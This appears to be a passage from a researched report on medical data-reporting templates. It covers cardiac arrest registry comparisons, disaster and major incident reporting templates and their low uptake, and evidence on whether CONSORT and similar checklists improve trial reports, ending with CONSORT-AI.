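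Masterson and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to the comparator group, predicting each patient's survival from age, sex, whether the arrest happened at home, CPR and defibrillation before the ambulance arrived, whether the ambulance took five minutes or less, and country. The model accounted for about 17% of the variation in survival. After adjustment for the other factors, Sweden still had an odds ratio of 4.40 (95% confidence interval 2.55 to 7.56), though the paper's table of results gives 4.28. An odds ratio is the number of survivors per death in one group divided by the number of survivors per death in another.

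Reading the odds ratio of 4.40 as a fourfold advantage would be a mistake, and Masterson and colleagues warn against it. The raw survival rates in the comparator group give an odds ratio of about 1.6, and differences in age and response time seem unlikely to have raised it to 4.40. A more likely reason is that the model allowed the effect of country to vary with the patient's sex and with whether the arrest happened at home. In such a model, the odds ratio for country applies to a single reference group, here apparently women who collapsed at home, so it is weak evidence about the average patient.

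There is little doubt that Swedish patients did better, since they did so in both sexes and every age group. The model left out patients' earlier illnesses and hospital treatment, and either or both could account for the unexplained part of the difference. Masterson and colleagues concluded that faster ambulances and more bystander CPR would probably save lives in Ireland but would be unlikely to bring survival up to the Swedish level.

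### Why the estimates run from 17% to 89%

Tjelmeland and colleagues list other researchers' estimates of the share of variation that the template's fields explain: 89% in the city of Toronto, 72% across several sites in North America and 51% across 12 countries. They conclude that the fields explain less as a comparison becomes more international, because interpretation, organisation and culture vary more. But these figures, and the 17% for Sweden and Ireland that would seem to extend the sequence, do not all measure the same quantity. The trend disappears when they are sorted by what they measure.

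Fields that predict well which patients survive may explain little of the gap in survival rates between places. Suppose two services each treat 100 patients whose arrest someone witnessed and 100 whose arrest nobody witnessed. At the first service, 30 of the witnessed patients and two of the others survive, and at the second, 20 and one do. Knowing whether there was a witness helps a lot in predicting whether a patient survived. Yet it explains none of the gap between the services' survival rates of 16% and 10.5%, because both had the same mix of patients.

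*Predicting survival after out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (2010) reports how well the template's fields explained survival for 10,681 patients at seven North American sites, where survival ranged from 4.6% to 14.7%. The fields predicted 72% of the variability in survival among patients, which is the figure people usually quote, but accounted for only 43.6% of the difference between sites.

Even the 72% is not a share of variation in the ordinary sense. It comes from the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen survivor a better prognosis than a randomly chosen patient who died. A model that guesses blindly has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUC of 1, so researchers sometimes rescale it to run from 0 to 100%:

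discrimination = (AUC − 0.5) / 0.5

The North American model had an AUC of 0.86, which converts to 72%. The Toronto researchers planned to use the same formula, and if they did, their 89% corresponds to an AUC of about 0.945. Their planned predictors also included whether the patient had a pulse on arrival at hospital, which is a result of the resuscitation and makes prediction much easier. In the 12-country data, 85% of survivors had a pulse on arrival, compared with 15% of those who died. The Toronto figure also comes from one city, so it can't show how well the fields explain differences between cities.

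The 12-country study, *International variation in survival after out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Dyson, Brown and colleagues, 2019), pooled 86,759 cases from 12 registries and 232 ambulance agencies. Before any adjustment, the variance in survival between agencies was 0.2883 on the model's scale. Adding the template's fields reduced it to 0.1424, so the fields explained 51% of the variance (1 − 0.1424/0.2883). The model with these fields had an AUC of 0.85, which would be 70% on the rescaled measure.

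| Data | Predicting which patients survive | Explaining gaps between places |
|---|---|---|
| Toronto | 89%, probably rescaled AUC | Not applicable |
| Seven North American sites, all arrests | 72%, rescaled AUC | 43.6% |
| Seven North American sites, comparator group | 40% | 22.3% |
| 12 registries, all arrests (Dyson and colleagues) | 70%, rescaled AUC | 51% |
| Sweden and Ireland, comparator group (Masterson and colleagues) | 17%, Nagelkerke R² | Not estimated |

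Within each column, going from one continent to four barely changes how well the fields predict survival, and slightly raises the share of the gap between places that they explain. The larger drop is between all arrests and the comparator group. A shockable first rhythm was the strongest predictor that Dyson and colleagues found, multiplying the odds of survival by almost nine. Everyone in the comparator group has a shockable rhythm and a witness, so neither can explain differences in survival within that group.

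The 17% belongs in the first column, though it comes from a different formula, Nagelkerke's R². This measures how much better a model fits than one that gives every patient the same chance, scaled to a maximum of 1, and it has no simple conversion to or from a rescaled AUC. The 17% also includes the country's own contribution to the prediction, so the shared fields alone explained 17% at most. Masterson and colleagues nevertheless describe it at one point as variation between countries, and Dyson and colleagues set it beside the 22.3% as if both measured gaps between places. Nobody has estimated how much of the gap between Sweden and Ireland the fields explain.

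The 51% figure is the most relevant of these numbers for comparing services. The sample was international, but 210 of the 232 agencies belonged to one North American research network. Dyson and colleagues repeated the analysis without that network and got a broadly similar result.

The missing data are a bigger concern. Cause of arrest was missing for 62% of the Taipei registry's cases, and four registries had no data on whether crews gave chest compressions. In the pooled data, Sweden's bystander CPR rate is 97.9% for arrests that the crew did not witness, but 39% of the entries were blank. If every blank meant "no", the true rate would be about 60%. Dyson and colleagues kept cases with missing data in the model and treated "missing" as one more answer. Because the blanks were concentrated in particular registries, the model could have attributed differences between registries to the fields,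 which would make 51% too high. Inconsistent coding could equally have made it too low.

The share explained also doesn't measure how good the data are. If services differed only in the skill of their paramedics, perfectly recorded patient data would explain none of the variation. Dyson and colleagues suggest that the other half could come from hospital care, poverty, the quality of CPR or how early doctors withdraw life support, but also from inconsistent definitions and missed cases. The 49% alone can't distinguish a real difference in care from a difference in record-keeping.

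### Comparisons with and without a template

All of these studies describe data that people collected under a template or that researchers converted to fit one. They show that many hospitals and ambulance services can fill in most of the fields. But none compares the same services before and after they adopted a template, or similar services with and without one, so the studies can't show how much of that is due to the template.

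The Norwegian audit comes closest to such a comparison. Crews there normally fill in a dedicated paper form, which staff use to enter the case in the registry. Most of the cases the audit recovered had no such form, so staff had to reconstruct them from other ambulance and hospital records. Information on whether anyone witnessed the arrest was missing or unknown for 117 of the 345 recovered cases, or 34% (the paper prints 43%), compared with 3% of the cases already registered. Information on whether the ambulance crew gave CPR was missing for 6% of the recovered cases and almost none of the registered ones. Data on bystander CPR and the place of arrest were about equally complete in both groups.

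A form with a specific question about witnesses very probably yields more answers than a search through old notes. But crews that forgot the form may also have been less diligent in their notes, in which case the comparison overstates the form's effect. The comparison also covers only one registry's paper form, and a form the registry designed itself might have worked just as well as one based on an international template.

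The centres in the trauma study could also be compared by whether they already used the template. Ten of the 24 had already adopted all or some of its fields, and the other 14 collected them only for the study. The main results combine the two groups. Even if they were separated, a difference would not show that the template improved data quality, because centres that adopt a template early are likely to have already cared about their data.

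Simple comparisons over time have a similar weakness. The Norwegian registry missed fewer cases each year from 2015 to 2017, which the researchers attributed to training and feedback for the people who enter the data. Norway had also made cardiac arrest a reportable condition in 2013, and the last health trusts started reporting only in 2016. Someone comparing the registry's early and late years could easily mistake the effects of these changes for effects of the template it was using.

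Adopting a shared template can give a registry data it didn't collect before, which is clear without a controlled study. Japan's national registry, for example, had no data on first heart rhythm until it adopted the Utstein fields in 2005. It is much less certain that switching to a shared template helps a service that already keeps its own records to leave fewer blanks, find more of its cases or classify patients more consistently. Researchers could test this by having services switch on randomly chosen dates and comparing samples of entries with the original records before and after each switch. Randomised studies of this general kind exist for the checklists that medical researchers use to report clinical trials.

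## Disaster and major incident templates and their low use

Cardiac arrest and trauma registries have had plenty of reports to check, but hardly anyone has filled in the templates for disaster medicine. Specialists have been writing these for more than 20 years, and modelled some of them on the cardiac arrest template. The best-documented attempt is an online form for "major incidents", events such as train crashes and mass shootings that demand far more than an ambulance service's usual resources. It collected reports on eight incidents in its first three years.

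### Why disasters are harder to put into a template

Disasters are harder to count than cardiac arrests because they have no unit comparable to the single patient. WADEM's *Health Disaster Management* (2002), guidelines from the World Association for Disaster and Emergency Medicine, criticizes databases for listing both earthquakes and famines as disasters, although an earthquake may do no damage and a famine is already a disaster. Of two Swedish institutes that count armed conflicts, one calls a conflict "major" at more than 100 deaths a year and the other at more than 25. "Affected", a standard column in disaster databases, could mean injured, bereaved, homeless or unable to travel.

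Debacker, Hubloue and colleagues (2012), in *Utstein-Style Template for Uniform Data Reporting of Acute Medical Response in Disasters*, accepted that no definition of "disaster" would suit everyone. They defined it as an event in which the medical need exceeds what the affected area can provide. This makes sense for responders, but it means that a count of disasters depends on local services as much as on events. A bus crash with 20 casualties could be a disaster in a remote Arctic district but not in London, where hospitals could treat them all.

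Disasters also lack a single outcome to compare. Survival works for cardiac arrest because almost nobody survives one without treatment. In a disaster, the death toll depends heavily on what happened before any ambulance arrived. WADEM compares a magnitude 6.9 earthquake in Armenia, which killed 25,000 people, with a magnitude 6.8 earthquake in Seattle, which by WADEM's count killed nobody, and attributes the difference to building codes. The death rate among the injured also misleads, because most of them are only lightly hurt. Suppose ten people are critically injured in each of two crashes, and two of the ten die. If the second crash also leaves 190 people with bruises, its death rate is 1% instead of 20%, though the doctors did equally well. Debacker and colleagues therefore prefer the death rate among survivors triaged as "immediate", meaning those who need treatment first. But this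 rate depends on the triage, which responders do in a hurry and sometimes get wrong.

The data are also spread across several organisations. Police, fire and ambulance services each know part of what happened, and the patients end up in several hospitals. Many survivors, including badly injured ones, get to hospital without an ambulance and so never appear in ambulance records. Responders treat patients first and write things down later, if at all. A doctor who manages one major incident in a career also doesn't get used to the form the way an ambulance crew that attends cardiac arrests every month does.

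### Three attempts at agreement

WADEM's task force worked on its guidelines for eight years. A steering committee met in North America, Europe and Japan, invited other specialists to workshops in Gothenburg in 1997 and Lyon in 2001, and questioned a working group by post and over the internet. It blamed the poor state of disaster research on the lack of standard definitions, a conceptual framework and an agreed set of indicators.

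The guidelines dealt mostly with the first two. They include a glossary, divide society into 14 "basic societal functions", and split every disaster into phases according to what is happening, so that the first phase of an earthquake, which lasts under a minute, can be compared with the first phase of a drought, which may last years. This is a clever way to handle different kinds of disaster, but the framework is meant for researchers planning a study, and a paramedic could not fill it in after a train crash. WADEM conceded that many existing indicators had not been properly substantiated and hoped that studies using the guidelines would produce better ones.

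Debacker's group wanted measurable fields. It began with 20 people in Novara, Italy, in June 2009, and 16 of them, from eight countries, completed the work. They drew up candidate fields in Brussels, then voted online and kept only those that at least 80% of members chose. A second round sought full consensus on the remaining fields and counted silence as agreement. In November 2010 the group met at Utstein Abbey, where the first cardiac arrest meeting had taken place. Four panels rotated between four moderators every 90 minutes so everyone discussed every topic. In the final vote, a single "nay" could reject a field.

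Despite the veto, the template is long. Its 15 data elements contain more than 60 indicators, and the group made all of them core. These include the percentage of operating rooms in use for the most urgent patients at 30-minute intervals, and both the mean and the median length of stay in several departments. Separate lists cover the setting and the event, including humidity and wind direction. Debacker and colleagues knew that the template still needed field tests and planned a revision within two years. They also thought that disaster research needed dedicated teams ready to leave at short notice, and filling in this template would probably require such teams.

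By then there were plenty of templates. *Systematic literature review to identify templates* (Fattah, Rehn and colleagues, 2013) screened 8,497 articles and found ten templates or sets of data. Three were for exercises, two were guidelines for journal articles, two assessed the response, two came from analyses of past disasters, and one was the Utstein-style template. None was specifically for prehospital medical care. *Essential key indicators for disaster medical response* (Rådestad, Jirwe and colleagues, 2013) used a Delphi process to choose indicators for another template, a national protocol.

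Fattah's group then wrote an eleventh. Fattah, Rehn and colleagues (2014), in *A consensus based template for reporting of pre-hospital major incident medical management*, noted that the existing ten had seen limited use and that nobody had tested whether they were feasible. They invited the authors of earlier European templates, four of whom joined, and added nine nominated experts, which made 13 people from ten countries. Their method was a modified nominal group technique:

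1. Each expert proposed up to 30 fields. This gave 339 suggestions, or 270 once the organisers had merged the duplicates.
2. Each expert ranked a top 45, with 45 points for first place, 44 for second and so on, plus two points for every appearance on a list. Forty-one fields scored more than 100 points.
3. The group met for two days in Norway to discuss the 41 fields and draft a template.
4. Members revised the draft by email, and people with experience of testing questionnaires for Norway's statistics office suggested improvements.

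The finished template had 48 fields, seven more than had passed the vote. Of these, 11 describe the local ambulance system before the incident, 8 the incident, 13 the response, 14 the patients, and 2 the lessons. The group defined a case as an incident that requires extraordinary ambulance resources "and is identified as a major incident in that system", so local authorities decide what counts. Fattah and colleagues said that the database could not supply denominators for studying how often major incidents happen, and that doing so would require mandatory national registries.

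### Eight incidents in three years

The website opened in December 2013. Anyone involved in the early medical response could register, save a draft and submit a report for free, and two reviewers read each report before publication. *Implementing a template for major incident reporting* (Fattah, Rehn and Wisborg, 2015) presented the five reports from the first year. They covered a prison fire in Chile, a school shooting in Finland, a 150-car pile-up on an English bridge, and, in Norway, the Utøya terrorist attack and a bus that overturned at Skaidi. All five incidents had happened before the site opened.

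By January 2017 the database held eight incidents and two exercises. *Trials and tribulations* (Hardy and Fattah, 2017) describes this as two years' work, though the site had been open for three. Fattah and colleagues had cited an average of more than 700 natural and technological emergencies a year worldwide. Many of these would not fit the template, but eight is still very few. Doctors were still writing about disasters in journals. Hardy and Fattah found nine articles on the Paris attacks of November 2015, on which the database had no report. All nine were in effect case reports, and none covered the whole emergency response.

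To find out what was wrong with the template, Fattah, Agledahl and colleagues (2017), in *Experience With a Novel, Global, Open-Access Template for Major Incidents*, approached the 12 people who had used it or been asked to use it by the project. Seven gave interviews, four of whom had submitted reports. They liked the idea and found the website easy to start with, but they thought the questions were too many and too detailed, and some seemed pointless. Several discovered how much work was involved only after they had begun. One spent a long time working out English terms that did not match those in the informant's own language. Others could not get patient data or times because confidentiality rules prevented it or the ambulance service had never recorded them.

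The informants' main complaint was that they didn't know what the report was for. A report could provide scientific data or pass on experience, and these purposes call for different forms. A researcher comparing a hundred incidents needs the number of patients in each category, while an ambulance manager preparing for the next incident mostly wants to know what went wrong. Informants also asked whether a report represented the views of its author or of the author's employer. This matters a good deal when something has gone wrong, and some feared that readers would use the reports to find "scapegoats". One informant worried that reports would always recommend centralisation and so help to close local hospitals.

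The project had other difficulties that were outside its reporters' control:

- **Privacy.** Norway's data protection authority approved the database on condition that it hold no data on fewer than six patients, in case readers could identify them. If this applies to each entry in the form, a small incident can lose most of its patient data. Twenty casualties spread evenly over four triage categories would leave five in each, and the report could give none of the four numbers.
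- **Money.** One charity, the Norwegian Air Ambulance Foundation, paid for the website. Three medical organisations endorsed it, which brought publicity but no funds.
- **Duty.** Nobody had to report. Fattah and colleagues called reporting a moral and ethical imperative, but the people they were addressing had to do it in their spare time.

In December 2015 the project replaced the template with a version meant to be easier to use, and offered it as a download so that people could see how much work it involved before they started. It also began translations, made an animated video and opened the database to reports on exercises, which are easier to plan for. But the database grew only from five incident reports in August 2015 to eight in March 2017, so the new version brought in at most three in its first 15 months.

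In a doctoral thesis on the project, Fattah (2017) said the main challenge was obtaining reports, but saw reason for optimism because the template was still new. In January 2018 RAKOS, a regional centre for emergency medicine research in Stavanger, took over the website and spent part of that year cleaning up its software. RAKOS's *Major Incident Reporting (MIR)*, a web page last updated in 2026, describes the database as "far from finished" and lists improving the software and registering more events as work for the coming years. The page does not give the number of reports.

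### What the reports could show

Hardy, Fattah and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic reporting to improve the emergency medical response to major incidents*, tried comparing the eight incidents. Between 20 people (in the overturned bus) and 1,900 (in the prison) were at risk. Ambulances arrived soonest in Mexico, England and Finland, after 6, 11 and 12 minutes, and these were the only three countries with one telephone number for all emergency services. Location may also explain two of these times, since the Mexican incident was a gas explosion at a city hospital, where an ambulance can't have been far away, and the Finnish one was also in an urban area. Eight cases are too few to settle the question, and Hardy and colleagues treat the pattern as a hypothesis for a larger study.

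The written answers were more reliable. Five of the eight reports described communication failures, and three described the lack of a triage system shared by all responders. These are probably real problems, but case reports had described similar ones for years without any template, and WADEM had already complained in 2002 that after-action reports kept repeating the same issues.

Jokela, Viinamäki and colleagues used a Finnish exercise, Barents Rescue in September 2015, to test whether different people would report the same incident alike. The organisers staged a collision between a tourist bus and a truck loaded with chemicals, with about 50 casualties. Four pairs of ambulance staff with nursing degrees each filled in part of the template. *Inter-rater reliability of a global major incident reporting template* reports a kappa of 0.30 for the yes-or-no questions on communication and triage,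 which corresponds to agreement on about 65% of answers if chance alone would produce agreement half the time. The written answers matched well on triage and the chain of command and less well on communication.

The study was small, and its report puts the number of yes-or-no questions at 16 in one place and 22 in another. The teams also stood in different spots and had patients to treat, so even if the questions were clear, they may have disagreed because they saw different things. A study of Finland's helicopter ambulance registry fits that explanation, because its staff worked from written scenarios and all had the same facts. Virkkunen and Tommila report kappas of 0.68 to 0.83 for several fields in that study, though their version of kappa tends to give higher values, which makes the contrast look larger than it is.

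Better definitions would do little to help a reporter who could not see what happened from their side of the bus. Jokela and colleagues suggest using observers with no patients to look after. That is possible in an exercise, but at a real crash nobody is free to stand and watch. Hardy and colleagues suggest letting several people contribute to one report, since pre-hospital anaesthetists had written most of the eight reports. This seems more practical, though each report would then need several volunteers, and the project has struggled to find one.

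### Paying for reports

Hardy and Fattah also proposed paying for reports. Their model was the English trauma registry, the Trauma Audit and Research Network (TARN). They attribute its high submission rates to the money hospitals receive for sending data on severely injured patients within 25 days of discharge or death. In *Changing the System*, Moran, Lecky and colleagues (2018) give the payments as £1,406 for a moderately severe case and £2,819 for a more severe one. The payments are meant to fund the extra services of the regional trauma networks, which began across England in April 2012, two years after London's.

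| Year, April to March | Hospitals submitting | Cases in the study |
|---|---|---|
| 2008/09 | 91 | 8,903 |
| 2011/12, the last before the national networks | 164 | 23,211 |
| 2012/13 | 175 | 28,239 |
| 2016/17 | 169 | 44,059 |

The figures from Moran and colleagues don't support the idea that hospitals joined for the money. Of the net gain of 78 hospitals over the period, 73 came before the national networks started. Only the 27 major trauma centres can receive the payment, so most of the 169 hospitals submitting in 2016/17 did so without it, and hospitals pay a subscription to take part. The payment may still have led the major trauma centres to report more of their cases, and sooner, which a count of hospitals would not show.

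TARN had other advantages that a disaster database lacks. Hospitals have audit coordinators who enter the data as part of their job, and an average of about 260 cases per hospital in 2016/17 was enough work to justify employing them. A hospital that has one major incident in ten years won't hire anyone to report it. A fee for disaster reports would have to cover the time spent getting records from the police, the fire service and other hospitals, which a charity-funded website could hardly afford. Hardy and Fattah therefore thought payment was most likely to work if governments and local authorities became involved.

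Submitting trauma data in England, previously encouraged, has since become mandatory. According to NHS England's *National major trauma registry (NMTR)*, the University of Manchester handed TARN over in 2023, when TARN was receiving about 110,000 cases a year from England, Wales, Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland. NHS England's *National Major Trauma Registry (NMTR) Version 1.0*, a formal notice, requires data to be submitted to TARN's successor.

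### Was it the form or the lack of a duty?

People who struggled with the 2014 template blamed its length and unclear purpose. But Fattah and colleagues could only interview people who had already used it or whom the project had asked to use it. Most doctors who respond to major incidents belong to neither group, and the template's 48 questions can't explain why those who had never heard of it didn't use it. A simpler version in 2015 also brought in few reports, which is a rough test of whether the design was to blame. Ten earlier templates with quite different designs had not caught on either. It seems more likely that they shared a problem outside the form than that they were all too long.

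For *A Qualitative Study on Researchers’ Experiences after Publishing Scientific Reports*, Svensøy, Nilsson and Rimstad (2021) interviewed ten people from eight countries who had published reports on fires, shootings, earthquakes and other incidents, and who were therefore unusually keen on reporting. Most had started on their own initiative, often with no time set aside for it. They chose a guideline or template largely because it was easy to find and use, and few had known of it beforehand. One had asked other regions for data without success. Another said that a case report is more interesting to read and easier to publish, while a database entry brings its author no immediate reward.

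The evidence suggests that the templates are little used mainly because people have no obligation to complete them, rather than because of the form itself. Obligation here includes an employer's instruction and paid hours for the work, as well as a legal requirement.

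## Reporting checklists for clinical trials, including trials of AI

Unlike the disaster database, medical journals can refuse to publish a paper until its authors complete a form. They also handle enough similar papers to randomly assign which authors must use the form, an experiment that nobody has run on registries.

The best-known form is CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), a checklist for randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance. Trial researchers, statisticians, epidemiologists and journal editors developed it in the mid-1990s because they were concerned about the quality of trial reports (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012, *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*). It was first published in 1996 and revised in 2001 and 2010. The current version, *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025),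 is too new for any of the studies below to have tested it.

An ambulance crew records an event in a registry template by filling each field with a value, such as a time or a heart rhythm. CONSORT applies to the write-up of a study, where the author has to describe each item in prose. One item is allocation concealment, the steps that stopped the people recruiting patients from knowing which treatment the next patient would get. On the checklist itself, the author typically enters only the page number of the description. A completed checklist therefore contains almost no data, and counting its blanks doesn't show whether the paper is complete.

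An AI evaluation report resembles a trial report more than a registry entry because it describes a procedure that its authors designed. AI researchers have written similar checklists for their own tests, including STREAM, which covers tests of dangerous capabilities.

### Journals that endorse CONSORT

Turner's team summarised a review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. The review drew on 50 evaluations of 16,604 trials and mainly compared journals that endorsed CONSORT with journals that did not. A journal counted as endorsing if it supported CONSORT in an editorial, recommended it in its instructions to authors, or required a completed checklist. Endorsing journals did better on 25 of 27 measures, and five of those differences were significant at the strict 1% level. The table gives the share of trials that reported each item adequately in endorsing journals,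 divided by the share in other journals.

| Item | Ratio (99% confidence interval) | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation concealment | 1.81 (1.25 to 2.61) | 2,396 |
| How the researchers chose the sample size | 1.61 (1.13 to 2.29) | 1,843 |
| How they generated the random sequence | 1.59 (1.38 to 1.84) | 2,231 |
| Scientific background | 1.07 (1.01 to 1.14) | 513 |
| Details of the treatments | 1.00 (0.95 to 1.05) | 638 |
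| Who could take part | 0.95 (0.56 to 1.62) | 683 |

If 30% of trials in the other journals described allocation concealment, a ratio of 1.81 would mean that 54% of those in endorsing journals did. The largest ratios are for technical points that an author could easily forget. Descriptions of treatments and participants, which most authors would presumably include without a checklist, show no sign of benefit.

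None of the 50 evaluations was a randomised experiment. Journals that endorse CONSORT may have stricter editors or attract more experienced authors, and reporting may have improved over time anyway. Turner and colleagues rated the validity of many evaluations as low or unclear. Four of the five researchers disclose that they worked on CONSORT. The most serious limitation is that they couldn't find out what endorsing journals did, so a journal whose editor read every checklist counted the same as one that only mentioned CONSORT on a web page. The evidence for other guidelines is weaker still. *Endorsements of five reporting guidelines for biomedical research by journals* cites a review of nine of them that reached no clear conclusion about endorsement.

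Cisneros-Barrios, Hernández-Delgado and colleagues (2026), in *EQUATOR reporting guideline use and editorial enforcement in four medical specialties*, graded the written policies of 20 journals on a six-level scale of strictness. They found no significant correlation between a journal's grade and how often its authors mentioned using a suitable guideline. The rates at the three journals with the strictest policies were 7%, 17% and 120%. The last rate exceeds 100% because authors also cited guidelines in papers for which the researchers thought none was needed. This is a weak test of enforcement. The researchers read the policies in October 2025, but the articles from 15 of the journals dated from 2019. An author can also mention a guideline without following it.

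### Asking for a checklist

Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019) tested a required checklist in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*. Their trial, IICARus, used ARRIVE, a guideline for reporting animal experiments. Between March and June 2015, they randomly assigned 1,689 manuscripts submitted to the journal *PLOS ONE* to its usual process or an email requesting an ARRIVE checklist with page numbers. The manuscripts' authors, academic editors and peer reviewers did not know about the experiment. The email told authors that their paper could not advance without the checklist, but the journal let papers through if authors ignored two requests. Nobody compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts.

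The journal accepted 672 of the papers, 332 of them from the checklist group. Of those 332, 301 (91%) came with a checklist, but requiring one did little to improve the papers. Trained assessors, who didn't know which group a paper came from, found that no paper in either group met all 38 items in the guideline. The median paper met 39.5% of the relevant items in the checklist group and 36.8% in the other, a difference of about one item. The only statistically significant improvement was in describing the animals' living conditions, such as food, light and temperature, which 74% of papers in the checklist group did, compared with 52% in the other. About 19% of papers in each group reported whether the people measuring the results knew which animals had received the treatment.

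These results don't rule out a small general benefit. The researchers planned a sample large enough to detect a rise from 30% to 50% on a single requirement, so they could easily have missed smaller gains. Of the 38 percentages in their detailed results, 29 are higher in the checklist group, mostly by a few points. For example, 42% of papers with the checklist reported whether animals had been assigned at random, compared with 29% without it, though the team did not test this difference formally. But the median paper with the checklist spent nine days in the editorial office instead of six.

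The guideline was also hard to apply. Agreement between assessors (kappa) was 0.90 on whether the title named the species, but slightly below zero on whether the paper specified its unit of analysis (for example, the individual animal or the cage). An author can't be sure that a paper meets a requirement if trained assessors can't agree on whether it does.

Observational studies of the *Nature* journals suggest the opposite. *A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research* examined 80 animal studies from 2013 and 2015, before and after *Nature* introduced a mandatory checklist. Reporting of randomisation, blinding and sample size improved at least three times as much in *Nature* as in *Cell*, which did not require a checklist. *Did a change in Nature journals’ editorial policy for life sciences research* compared papers in the *Nature* journals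 with matched papers from elsewhere, and Hair and colleagues cite it as evidence of a significant improvement. The *Nature* journals asked for the checklist at revision, when authors are closer to publication and may take more care. But neither study assigned the policy at random, and other changes at the journals could have contributed.

*Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting* describes a randomised trial of a checklist at the revision stage. The trial found no overall benefit, which counts against timing as the explanation. It involved researchers revising papers for more than 40 journals. The intervention group used a website that combined CONSORT with any relevant extensions, and had to send the resulting checklist to the editor. Extensions add items for a particular design or treatment, such as trials that randomise whole clinics. The control group could only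 generate a diagram of how participants moved through the trial.

Reminding peer reviewers did not help either. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) describes two randomised trials in which some reviewers were emailed a list of the ten most important and poorly reported items. Among 243 published trial reports, the average paper adequately covered 69.3% of the ten items if its reviewers had received the email and 66.6% if they had not. Among 178 published trial plans, the figures were 46.1% and 45.6%.

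### When the box is ticked but the information is missing

Authors often fill in a checklist to describe the paper they have already written, without changing the paper. *GoodReports*, a pilot study of a website that helps authors find the right checklist, compared 20 manuscripts before and after their authors filled one in. Fifteen of the 20 did not improve on any of the methods items, though most still lacked several.

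Blanco, Biggane and colleagues (2018), in *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported*, looked for items that trial authors had ticked as reported but had not reported. They randomly selected 12 trials from three journals that publish authors' checklists. Six of the trials needed a CONSORT extension, but none of their authors had used one, although all the extensions had been available for years. For the other six trials, the team compared the checklist with the published paper on six important items and found inconsistencies in all but one trial.

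In one of the others, the authors ticked the item on allocation concealment. They wrote that they had made a card for each possible order of the tests and picked one "blindly" for each participant. The item requires that the order be kept secret until the participant is enrolled, and this description doesn't show that anyone did so. A reader who trusted the tick would assume a safeguard that the trial may not have had.

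Twelve trials are too few to estimate how common false ticks are, and a more lenient reader might have accepted some of these descriptions. The errors also need not be dishonest, since Blanco and colleagues suggest that authors may misunderstand what an item requires. For example, the item on blinding begins "if done", so researchers who ran a trial without blinding may think they can skip it. Editors and reviewers may then see a completed checklist and assume that somebody has dealt with the matter. Blanco's team proposed asking authors to give the section and paragraph for each item instead of the page, and to update the checklist before publication so that editors have another chance to check it.

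### Checking the checklist

*Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020) tested what happens when someone checks the reporting. The study randomised 24 trial reports at *BMJ Open*, all submitted with a completed CONSORT checklist. At the start, the average report adequately covered fewer than five of eight core items, which is further evidence that a completed checklist does not guarantee complete reporting.

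For half of the papers, a doctoral student who knew CONSORT well used the checklist to find the relevant passages and judged whether each was adequate. He then wrote specific requests, with examples of good wording, which the editor sent to the authors along with the peer reviews. For example, he might ask who exactly did not know the patients' treatments, because "double-blind" leaves that unclear. After revision, the checked papers adequately reported an average of 7.0 of the eight items, and the others 5.7. After adjustment for starting scores, the gain was 1.43 items (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 2.58).

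The trial was small. The journal also rejected six of the papers after review, so the team had to assume their final scores. The benefit would disappear if the three rejected papers in the checked group had not improved and the three in the control group had reached full marks. That seems very unlikely, since none of the nine revised control papers reached full marks. But a single specialist at one journal did all the checking, and others might do it less well.

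The main obstacle is time. Checking just eight items took an average of 87 minutes per paper. When the IICARus trial began, *PLOS ONE* was publishing about 5,000 animal studies a year. Checking that many at the same speed would take 7,250 hours, the work of roughly four full-time employees, excluding the papers it rejected.

AI could reduce the work of checking whether papers follow these checklists. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025) tested language models on this task without giving them worked examples. They were good at recognising items that papers reported properly but unreliable at detecting omissions, the skill that matters most for catching items ticked on the checklist but missing from the paper. GPT-4o scored 0.521 on a measure for which 1 is perfect. AI models have improved a great deal since then, so the result may no longer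 hold.

### Help with the first draft

Authors can use the checklist while they write, rather than having the finished paper checked against it. In *Impact of an online writing aid tool*, Barnes, Boutron and colleagues (2015) asked 41 master's and doctoral students to write the methods section of a trial report in four hours, each from a different real protocol (the detailed plan of a trial). For three of the section's six parts, chosen at random, an online tool called COBWEB displayed the relevant CONSORT item above the text box as bullet points, with an example of good reporting.

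The students' sections scored 7.1 out of 10 for completeness with the tool and 5.0 without it. Scores rose most for the description of the trial's design, from 2.7 to 8.1, and did not clearly rise for blinding or outcomes, where they were already above 6 without the tool. The sections written with the tool were more complete than the published reports of the same trials, which appeared in two leading medical journals and scored 5.4.

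The setting was favourable, though, because the students had nothing else to do for four hours and the assessors looked for details that the tool had prompted the students to include. Barnes and colleagues also didn't measure whether the more complete sections were harder to read.

Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025), in *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, tested a similar idea with researchers writing up their own studies. Half received a Word document with the guideline's items placed under the relevant headings, and half received only a recommendation of which guideline to use. Of 130 participants, 37 returned a manuscript. Those with the template fully reported 57% of items, compared with 50% for the others. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 5 percentage points lower with the template to 18 points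 higher, so the trial doesn't confirm COBWEB's large effect outside the classroom or rule out a benefit from templates.

In these trials, requesting a form or sending a general reminder achieved little. The clear gains came when someone identified the details missing from a particular paper, or when a prompt appeared beside the text box as the author wrote.

### CONSORT-AI

Some medical trials now test AI systems, such as software that highlights suspicious growths during a colonoscopy or helps emergency dispatchers recognise a cardiac arrest. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (2020) introduced CONSORT-AI, an extension of CONSORT for such trials. It adds 14 items to the 37 in the 2010 version. Among other things, authors have to state the algorithm's version, which input data it accepted, how they handled poor-quality inputs,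 how its output affected decisions, and what errors it made.

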